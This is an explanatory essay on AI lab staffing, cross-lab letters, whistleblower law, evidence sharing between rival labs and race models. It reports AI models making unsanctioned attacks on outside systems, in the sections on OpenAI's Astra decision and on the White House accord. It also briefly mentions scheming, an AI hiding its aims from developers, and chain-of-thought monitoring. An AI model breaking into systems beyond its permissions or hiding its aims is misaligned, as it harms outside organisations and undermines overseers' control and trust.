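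Cancelling a release also leaves some risks in place. The decision resembles a delay, because OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults. An unreleased model can still do damage while the company uses it internally, and Jackson says OpenAI had repeatedly failed to keep its internal models from attacking outside organisations. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Nolan reported that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, soon after its pause.

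### Three dismissals

Eleven days after it confirmed the Astra decision, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press (October 2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

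The public statements do little to settle who is right. A company would probably cite its confidentiality rules whether it was punishing critics or only enforcing those rules, and sincere researchers would protest in either case. Better evidence would be the messages themselves, the rule OpenAI says the researchers broke, and how it treated other employees who broke the same rule but had not raised safety concerns. The Astra decision doesn't show that the company is right either, because a lab can take safety test results seriously and still punish staff who discuss safety with outsiders.

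All three presumably had scarce skills and knew a lot about OpenAI's models, which should have given them leverage. Ash's managers, in the earlier example, gave up a launch to avoid losing 30 researchers, but OpenAI's managers dismissed these three anyway. Perhaps they thought the three were replaceable, or valued control over information more than the work. Dismissals also differ from resignations in that managers choose who leaves and when.

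The dismissals could lead to sorting whatever the reason for them. If the three move to a more cautious lab or leave the frontier labs altogether, OpenAI's remaining staff will be less worried on average, just as if the three had resigned in protest. The effect on their former colleagues may be larger. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees deciding whether to object to the next launch don't know which account is true, but they have a reason to keep quiet if they think the researchers' version might be.

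## What staff of different labs can do together

An employee who is afraid to object alone may be willing to do it alongside hundreds of people at rival companies. Staff of different labs can sign the same letter, write papers together, change employers, report dangers to officials or refuse work at the same time. Each of these is a cross-lab channel, a way for evidence, arguments or pressure about risk to pass between labs. A channel can make up for sorting only if it reaches the staff of Ash, the more aggressive of the two hypothetical labs, and they are willing to accept the personal consequences of using it.

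### The pacing letter

Lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signers wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing the whole frontier, but didn't ask any lab to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the many signers he had talked to wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

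Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a tally Andrew Trask made that evening using staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff (rounded) | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,600 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,500 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,200 | 199 |

One copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 names, including 62 from Meta and none from xAI. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 signatories and listed xAI among their employers, so at least one person at xAI had signed by then.

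These shares are the closest available comparison of how worried each lab's staff are, and they fit the idea that worried researchers have gathered at Anthropic. But signing was also easiest there, because Amodei and several co-founders signed and the company endorsed the letter. About a quarter of all signatories withheld their names, so some evidently thought signing was risky. The Google DeepMind share is probably too high, since its 199 signatures include people from other parts of Google.

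The pacing letter's mild wording helped to attract signatures. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind signed that statement, and nobody at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek did, according to the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). The pacing letter drew about 70 times as many people from the same three companies, though AI had also advanced a good deal in the intervening nine months.

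Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the pacing letter was "softpedaling". The Decoder noted that the letter's signers also want different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be needed, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping". A signature therefore shows little about how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is.

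A joint letter may show more about whether a lab would ever stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can race to disaster because each suspects that the other will never stop, and sorting strengthens that suspicion. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Suppose managers at Birch, the cautious lab, see a 50% chance that Ash's managers would never stop. Suppose also that managers who would never stop have a 20% chance of letting their chief scientist sign such a letter, and other managers a 60% chance. If Ash's chief scientist signs, Birch's estimate falls to 25%. If not, it rises to 67%, so a letter can also deepen distrust of labs whose leaders don't sign.

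Within days, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said he had discussed the need for a slowdown with the White House and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. OpenAI's involvement makes the letter weaker evidence of staff pressure, since a company is unlikely to be very uncomfortable with a letter it helped write. It also means that rival managements had begun to work on the same text.

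The letter may have contributed to the August pauses, but the White House accord that followed in September set no limit on speed. In early October, Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council about losing control of AI agents, and Bengio, who spoke at the same meeting, found their speeches very similar to his own. Critics quoted by Axios in September said tech companies' lobbyists were doing the opposite of what the companies said in public. If so, an endorsement commits a company to very little.

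By 9 October, five signatories of the letter had publicly left their labs. Coxon and David Robinson had resigned, and OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. This doesn't show that signing puts a job at risk. Even at Anthropic's turnover rate, with 80% of recruits staying for two years, about two dozen of the 1,134 signatories would have left in those ten weeks for ordinary reasons.

Staff have also used a letter to try to stop the Department of War from playing their employers off against each other. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes this earlier appeal for limits on military AI, made while the department was pressing AI companies. The signers wrote that the department's strategy worked only "if none of us know where the others stand".

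### Papers by authors from rival labs

A joint paper can give more detail than a letter. In September 2026 the think tank GovAI published a paper warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) lists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the paper's authors, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. Their agreement makes it harder for either company's staff to dismiss the argument as a rival's propaganda.

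The paper is about a future danger, but at a press briefing the next day two of its GovAI authors, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, talked mostly about present failures. Chan said that labs run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards switched off, and that the safety tests they publish may not reflect how they use the models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already admitted to switching off safeguards in tests during which their models attacked other companies. A think tank's staff can put such facts together and criticise them more easily than a company's chief scientist, who needs an employer's goodwill.

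Joint technical papers are less sensitive. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Anyone at Ash can use the methods in a paper like this without conceding that catastrophe is likely. Staff risk little by writing one, because their employers normally approve papers before publication. But managers can also use that approval to keep out whatever embarrasses them, so joint papers spread arguments and methods more easily than bad news about a particular lab.

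### Carrying beliefs to a new employer

Researchers who change labs take their experience with them. Non-compete agreements are void in California, but researchers who switch labs there still aren't allowed to reveal trade secrets. They can tell new colleagues that their old lab takes risk lightly, but they often can't share the facts that persuaded them.

The larger difficulty is the direction in which people move. SignalFire's figures showed engineers moving from OpenAI to Anthropic eight times as often as the other way. If such moves partly reflect worry about AI, they mostly bring the cautious lab information about the aggressive one, but Ash's staff need to hear Birch's evidence. In the earlier example, if ten typical researchers moved from Birch to Ash, Ash's average catastrophe estimate would rise from 2.8% to 4.5%, while Birch's would stay at 22%. Few people would volunteer to make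 that move. In the Zurich job-market experiment, the people with the most scruples avoided the harmful job even though they could have done some good in it. A worried researcher who wanted to join Ash would also have to get past its recruiters.

### Whistleblower protection

A law that protects employees who report dangers applies to cautious and aggressive labs alike. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers or violations. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.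 Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models, as Coxon did, would probably have to rely on California's older protection for people who report breaches of the law. The act protects reports only to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It doesn't protect employees who warn METR, journalists or researchers at other labs.

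The European Union's protection is broader. Its whistleblower directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Whistleblowers can report straight to the authorities, and in some cases to the public, for instance if they have good reason to believe that danger is imminent. In the United States, federal protection is still a proposal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in 2025, would cover employees and contractors at AI companies nationwide. They could complain to the Department of Labor and then sue if it took too long to decide.

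No report made under the Californian or European rules appears to have become public, though officials would normally keep such reports confidential. California's attorney general has to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. People who made disclosures before these rules had little protection. Until 2024 OpenAI could threaten departing staff with the loss of vested shares unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked all frontier labs to let staff raise concerns publicly without retaliation.

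Protecting people who report dangers also helps only if someone at the lab is willing to report. Suppose that five people at a lab see evidence of a serious danger, and that a very worried researcher has a 30% chance of reporting it and anyone else a 2% chance. At a mixed lab, where a fifth of the staff are very worried, the chance of at least one report is 33%. At Ash after sorting, where nobody is very worried, it is 10%. A law that doubled each person's chance of reporting would raise Ash's figure only to 18%, well below the mixed lab's 33% without the law.

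One argument for staying at a lab is that somebody should be inside to sound the alarm. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay against joining the frontier labs, is sympathetic to this idea but doubts that it would work. A person who has spent years at a lab may have come to think of the danger as normal, as Bengio says of his own past, or may never see the crucial project.

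### Whether to leave or stay

In October 2026, Bengio made the best-known case for leaving the labs. He concedes that employees have "access to vastly more information and resources" than outsiders, but argues that their safety work does too little to slow the race, partly because it conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says each American company believes it must win the race because only it will use the technology morally, and he rejects that belief. He wants safety-minded staff to join independent work such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

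Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR, the independent evaluator. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who are terrified of the systems they build but feel trapped, because they expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop and may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton thinks even holding AI progress to its present pace could be a win, but doubts that politicians will act while the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies". A lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Benton therefore wants to show that independent checks are possible, but doesn't tell everyone else to leave.

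The disagreement predates the events of 2026. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that safety researchers help labs make commercial products and look responsible, which attracts idealistic recruits. Managers can also reassign them to work they never agreed to. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours replied that a job at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers.

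One commenter on Ellen's essay argued for staying, with reasoning close to that of the sorting models. The commenter said that anyone who turns down a job at a lab makes room for somebody less concerned about safety, and that the whole lab then becomes less careful because the beliefs of an organisation's members tend to converge. The commenter thought this was a reason to take even capability research jobs, because those researchers see more of what the lab is doing and colleagues find an engineer's fears harder to dismiss than a safety specialist's. Ellen answered that a community that refused such jobs together would send the public a message that scattered individual choices don't. He would rather see less talented people take them.

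The effect of a researcher's departure depends on which lab they leave, though both sides mostly discuss "the labs" as if they were alike. Suppose a worried researcher at Ash reduces its chance of causing a disaster by 1 percentage point. The same person at Birch would reduce Birch's chance by only 0.3 points, since many colleagues there would do similar work. As an evaluator, the researcher would reduce the risk by 0.3 points at every lab that let evaluators in. With four labs, the total changes as follows.

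| Researcher leaves for an evaluator | All four labs let evaluators in | All except Ash do |
|---|---|---|
| From Ash | 0.2 points safer | 0.1 points more dangerous |
| From Birch | 0.9 points safer | 0.6 points safer |

On these assumptions, leaving Birch helps in either case, since the evaluator puts pressure on several labs and Birch loses little. Leaving Ash removes dissent from the lab that most needs it, and the evaluator makes up for that loss only if Ash lets it in. Benton's choice therefore looks easier to defend than the same choice by a worried researcher at a lab with few other worried staff. Anthropic can also replace a safety researcher from a large pool of worried applicants, while Ash's next recruit would probably worry less than the person who left.

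The result depends on how much an insider at Ash achieves. If managers overrule the researcher so often that the benefit of staying is only 0.1 points, leaving is better even when Ash shuts evaluators out. Bengio believes that insiders achieve little and the commenter believes that they achieve a lot, but neither has measured it. Somebody who joined LawZero would also not provide the evaluator's benefit, because LawZero is building its own AI instead of inspecting other people's. Its work would make Ash safer only if Ash adopted its methods or governments required them.

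People who leave can also put pressure on every lab by speaking in public. Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon resigned, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), although the labs' chief executives added to it by calling for a slowdown. Giving up money made Coxon more credible, but Axios reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and still held shares in OpenAI. Someone who had worked only at Anthropic might have had to give up more to say the same thing.

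### Refusing together

If staff of several labs stopped work at the same time, no lab would fall behind the others because of its own employees' scruples. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a pledge to this end in May 2026. Signers would stop advancing AI models for at least K months once at least N employees of every frontier lab had signed. A website would publish the running totals without naming the labs, and would reveal the signers' names only once the condition was met. People could then show that they were willing to stop without yet risking their jobs. The proposal draws on synthetic biology, where researchers agreed to stop work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

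Requiring N people from *every* lab protects the signers, but a single lab with too few worried staff can then block the walkout. The proposal counts seven frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If pledges had matched signatures on the pacing letter, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would each have met a requirement of 100 on the first day. Meta would have fallen 38 short, and xAI would have had nobody. Walking out is also a far greater sacrifice than signing a letter, so the real numbers would be lower everywhere. The more thoroughly researchers sort by risk belief, the less likely every lab is to meet the requirement.

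Dropping the reluctant labs from the condition creates another problem. A commenter estimated that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would need xAI's staff to join. A six-month walkout at the leading labs might give the lead to a lab behind them. In the extended Armstrong model, the race is most dangerous when the labs are nearly level, and if Birch led, a walkout there would let Ash catch up before pulling ahead.

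Employers could dismiss signers, and a signer on an H-1B work visa who lost their job would have about 60 days to find a new sponsor. About two-thirds of top AI researchers in the United States studied elsewhere, although some now have permanent residence or citizenship. Researchers at Chinese labs could face consequences beyond losing a job. The organisers would also have to check where each signer worked without alerting the employer, and the proposal includes no way to do this.

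American labour law would partly protect some signers. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union, but it excludes supervisors and managers, among them many of the people a lab would find hardest to replace. It is doubtful whether the act protects a protest about what a company builds rather than how it treats its staff. The proposal's mildest option, turning up but agreeing to work only on safety, may be the riskiest legally, because the act generally does not protect employees who stay on the job and refuse part of it. An employer can also permanently replace people who strike over anything except its own unfair labour practices.

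Benton and an OpenAI employee who signed the pacing letter both note that companies would currently risk antitrust liability if they agreed to restrain themselves together. Workers are exempt when they withhold their labour together, but they can lose the exemption if they combine with their employers to restrain trade. The company endorsements that made the pacing letter impressive could therefore weaken the legal position of a walkout, especially if chief scientists helped to organise it.

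Security guards at the labs already have the means to stop work together. In September 2026, about 14,000 security officers who guard the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce authorised a strike (The News International, *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike*, 2026). They work for contractors, and their union can hold a vote across all those sites. They were also protesting against alleged unfair labour practices, and employers may not permanently replace workers who strike for that reason. AI researchers are far scarcer than guards, but they have no union across the labs to call a vote.

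## Evidence that labs and outside evaluators can share

Staff can carry arguments between labs, but companies own most of the evidence about danger, including test results, incident records and measurements of unreleased models. If Birch, the more cautious of the two hypothetical labs, showed its evidence to Ash, the more aggressive one, and Ash believed it, their estimates of the risk might move closer together without anyone changing jobs.

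### Why a rival may not believe a warning

Birch gains ground if Ash slows down, so Ash has reason to distrust any warning from Birch. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies two competing labs in this position. Each has a private early-warning system, a set of tests meant to catch a danger before it causes harm. Each decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its warning evidence to the other.

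The model has two main results. First, labs that fear losing their place in the race require too high a level of risk before they act, so even a compelling warning doesn't lead them to act together. This is called a "hysteresis trap", after the physics term for an effect that lags behind its cause. Second, a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when the lab receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

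Suppose Birch's tests raise an alarm 90% of the time if AI is on course for catastrophe and 10% of the time if it isn't. Birch tells Ash that the alarm has gone off. Ash may trust the report, or it may think there is a 50% chance that Birch would report an alarm whatever its tests showed. In the second case, Ash might also be able to rerun the tests, with an 80% chance of exposing a false report. The table gives Ash's new catastrophe estimate, starting from the averages in the earlier example with 200 researchers.

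| Ash's view of the warning | Mixed Ash, starting at 12.4% | Sorted Ash, starting at 2.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts it | 56% | 21% |
| Suspects exaggeration and cannot check | 20% | 5% |
| Suspects exaggeration, checks and finds nothing wrong | 40% | 12% |

Suspicion nearly cancels the warning's effect at the sorted lab, and being able to check the warning restores about half of that effect. Sorting probably also increases the suspicion, because Ash knows that Birch employs the field's most worried researchers and may expect them to overestimate danger.

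Selective disclosure can mislead without any false report. In an earlier example, three alarming safety tests raised a Birch researcher's catastrophe estimate from 10% to 47%. Suppose Birch ran ten tests and the other seven were reassuring. If each test comes out alarming 60% of the time when AI is on course for catastrophe and 30% of the time when it isn't, all ten results together would lower the estimate to under 2%. Rerunning the three alarming tests would not help Ash, because those results are genuine and Ash would still need to know that the other seven exist.

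The paper proposes a simple procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers. If labs settled on a scoring method in advance, Birch would find it harder to pick whichever measure looked worst. A lab far behind the leader may still be the hardest to convince, because it can't reproduce the leader's results on a model of its own.

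### Direct exchanges between labs

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published their findings. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models make up facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong.

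Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing exposes blind spots specific to one lab. Joint testing may also weaken a motive for racing. In David Tan's model, a player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first. Anthropic's result for o3 was evidence against that belief, and because it came from Anthropic's own tests, its staff would find it hard to dismiss as OpenAI's propaganda.

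The exercise covered only models that customers could already use, so it could not stop a launch. It also revealed little about the more powerful models that labs run internally, some with key safeguards switched off. OpenAI described it as a pilot. Both companies that took part already had many staff worried about AI risk, so a swap between Anthropic and xAI would have been a stronger test of the idea.

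Most exchanges between labs are less visible. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta had joined by the time Felstead wrote. The forum has a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced an agreement that lets members share safety information with one another, but Felstead found very few public details of how this works.

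Members share information voluntarily, so each can hold back anything embarrassing. The early-warning model predicts that the others will take this into account. But engineers who deal with one another regularly can ask awkward questions in private, and a member with similar models can try to reproduce a result. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement has ever changed a decision. xAI and the Chinese labs were not members, so information shared through the forum may not reach them.

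### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An evaluator who works inside a lab can see evidence that managers would not have chosen to share. Anthropic agreed to admit such evaluators in September 2026, and Zarkesh, though critical of the company, counts embedding them among its meaningful sacrifices. METR had begun assessing Anthropic in August, and its assessment gave rivals and the public an estimate they could not have made themselves of how much faster the company was now improving its models.

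METR's published report omits some of what the evaluators saw. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin strongly suspects that the full version contains measurements of Anthropic's training progress, though he has no inside information (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Rival labs therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot inspect.

Labs have some reason to believe METR, because it has no competing model. Its report on Anthropic also included some reassuring findings, which makes METR easier to believe when it publishes alarming ones. But evaluators recruit from the same pool as the labs. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR because he was worried, and if many others do the same, Ash may come to see METR's staff much as it sees Birch's.

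It is hard to tell whether the evaluators changed any decision at Anthropic, since the company had started moving engineers to security work before METR finished. Other labs won't necessarily follow Anthropic's example. One of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. Zarkesh adds that some cases will be ambiguous even with outside evaluators, so each lab will have to trust that its competitors are trying to keep to the spirit of any agreement.

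### OpenAI publishes its training losses

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that labs usually keep private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their progress and as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that developers try to reduce in pretraining.

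OpenAI disclosed the log-perplexity of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from its codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

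Pachocki acknowledged that the numbers give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Disclosures that hurt the sender are usually more believable than ones that help it. This one could also benefit OpenAI, since news that it is speeding up could attract investors and recruits. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate.

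Rivals cannot easily check the figures, because the test data comes from OpenAI's private code. Mowshowitz notes that scores also depend on a lab's training data and on its tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from the way it was measured, and OpenAI admits that it used little test data. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation. He thinks the figures are useful even if they can't yet be compared between labs, because each lab's trend would show whether that lab was accelerating.

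Altman hopes the field will agree on common limits, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for many possible pacing schemes. Perplexity's main weakness is that it covers only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 can do far more. Nearly all of the improvement came from later stages of training.

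In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that scores on a capabilities index rose 52% as fast among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity as among the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially once a cap forced labs to put all their effort into the other stages.

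By 30 November neither Anthropic nor Google had published comparable figures, and Mowshowitz called on both to do so. Anthropic has said it prefers to measure capabilities directly but, according to Mowshowitz, has not named a specific measure. Zarkesh expects each lab's preferences to partly reflect its competitive position. A cap on pretraining might suit OpenAI, and Anthropic might struggle to separate its honest objections to the idea from its commercial ones.

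### When knowing a rival's progress adds danger

Perplexity shows how fast a rival is moving but gives little information about how dangerous its models are. Information about capability and information about danger can affect a race differently, and both played a part in the American atomic bomb project. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the government to delay until physicists had done more calculations, which showed that this was very unlikely. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, say the project favoured speed over safety partly because the government didn't know how far Germany had got.

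In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing every team's capability usually makes a race more dangerous. Emery and colleagues find that this result depends on the extreme assumption that the team with even the slightest advantage is certain to win. They instead let the chance of winning rise gradually with a team's advantage, and call a race more decisive when small advantages matter more.

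Learning a rival's capability has two opposite effects. Labs that learn they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little chance of winning and the one ahead has little to fear, but labs that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. In Armstrong's model, with enmity at 0.5, a leader that learns it is ahead by 0.5 takes every precaution, while one that learns it is ahead by 0.1 takes only a fifth of them, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster. The second effect is larger in highly decisive races. In less decisive ones, labs gain less by cutting corners, and Emery and colleagues find that open information is often safer than secrecy.

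Frontier AI seems to have features of both cases. Labs regularly overtake one another, so a small lead doesn't settle the race, which favours openness. But the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and Emery and colleagues find that closely matched competitors are the ones who don't become more careful. OpenAI's figures could therefore calm a lab that was well behind and alarm one that was nearly level.

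Emery and colleagues also model races in which the losers' carelessness can contribute to a disaster. The more it contributes, the more dangerous the race becomes, whatever the competitors know about one another. Trailing labs cut more corners, and each lab is tempted to rely on the others' precautions. The losers' carelessness probably matters in an AI race, because a lab in second place still runs powerful models.

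In their model, labs choose only once, so they can't later respond to what they learn. When labs can respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. OpenAI's data included a model it was using only internally, so the data revealed its progress to rivals sooner than a launch would have.

Gan considers an extreme form of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes what it learns about improving capabilities. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research makes every lab's models more dangerous, including its own. In Gan's model, labs slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing also helps foreign competitors. Publishing a perplexity score is a much weaker step, because rivals learn that OpenAI has improved but not how.

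Information about danger can also speed up a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces labs that a full one would be worse than they had thought. Tan finds that a warning shot changes little on its own, because the winner still takes nearly everything. But it will make a player hurry if that player trusts its own system more than its rival's. In the earlier example, a player thought its own system had a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's had 45%, and it deployed once AGI was worth 10. If a warning shot raised its estimate of the cost of disaster from 100 to 200, it would deploy however little AGI was worth.

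If that player instead concluded from tests that its rival's system was as safe as its own, it would wait until AGI was worth 20, however harmful a disaster would be. Evidence that compares labs' systems may therefore do more to slow a race than evidence that AI in general is dangerous. Tan thinks a warning shot would help if it was severe enough to bring in new rules, such as rules that make developers liable for harm they cause or require the winner to share its gains.

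### Government testers and the White House accord

A government institute can test every lab's models and has no product to sell. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024. Microsoft has also signed one with the UK's AI Security Institute. The US agreements cover xAI, which was not part of the test swap or the Frontier Model Forum.

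In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system in which the government can take up to a month to check advanced models for national security risks before release (Newsday, 2026). An earlier version had allowed 90 days (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, says officials met Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August to review the finished framework, which includes confidentiality terms and a classified threshold.

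Secrecy makes companies more willing to hand over their models, but it keeps the results from other labs. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to publish the framework in its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, sent on 9 September 2026. If officials warned Ash about a finding from Birch's model, Ash could not check it. They could be more persuasive by running the same test on Ash's own model, since Ash's staff could repeat it. Britain's institute has published some of its findings, including GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations, so other labs can at least compare them with their own.

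The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September has the widest membership of any of these channels. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text sets out four layers of control:

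1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same kind of check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also promised to keep their models from breaking into other systems. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. Outsiders have little reason to suspect the three companies of exaggerating evidence against themselves. Mascellino links the wording on hacking to these reports. If that is right, this is one of the few cases in which evidence from several labs seems to have shaped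 a commitment that covers all of them.

The accord is weaker as a way of sharing further evidence. It doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so Birch would not learn what Ash's auditor found. An auditor can also confirm that a lab's controls work as designed without judging whether the models are too dangerous to build. The regular meetings may be more useful, because they bring Meta and xAI into discussions of safety standards with OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under the accord.

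Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts it will not slow the race. If the audits made safety research more productive, labs in the model would race faster, cancelling 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

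### Antitrust limits

American antitrust law makes the most useful agreements between labs the hardest to reach. Felstead examines four possible objections to cooperation on safety: that it restricts output, fixes prices, divides up a market, or lets competitors exchange sensitive information. An agreement to pause development whenever a model crossed a danger threshold could look like a deal to restrict output, and details of a lab's training progress are sensitive commercial information. But sharing methods for detecting deception in a model takes no product off the market.

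Labs may avoid even lawful cooperation because an investigation would be expensive whatever its outcome. In 2024, Anthropic asked the government for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. That year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew guidelines in which they had accepted that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the regular meetings promised in the accord may raise antitrust concerns.

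OpenAI avoided much of the problem by publishing its perplexity figures on its own initiative, but a common cap on perplexity would require an agreement. Labs can also give evidence to METR or a government institute, which can compare their results without revealing one company's secrets to another.

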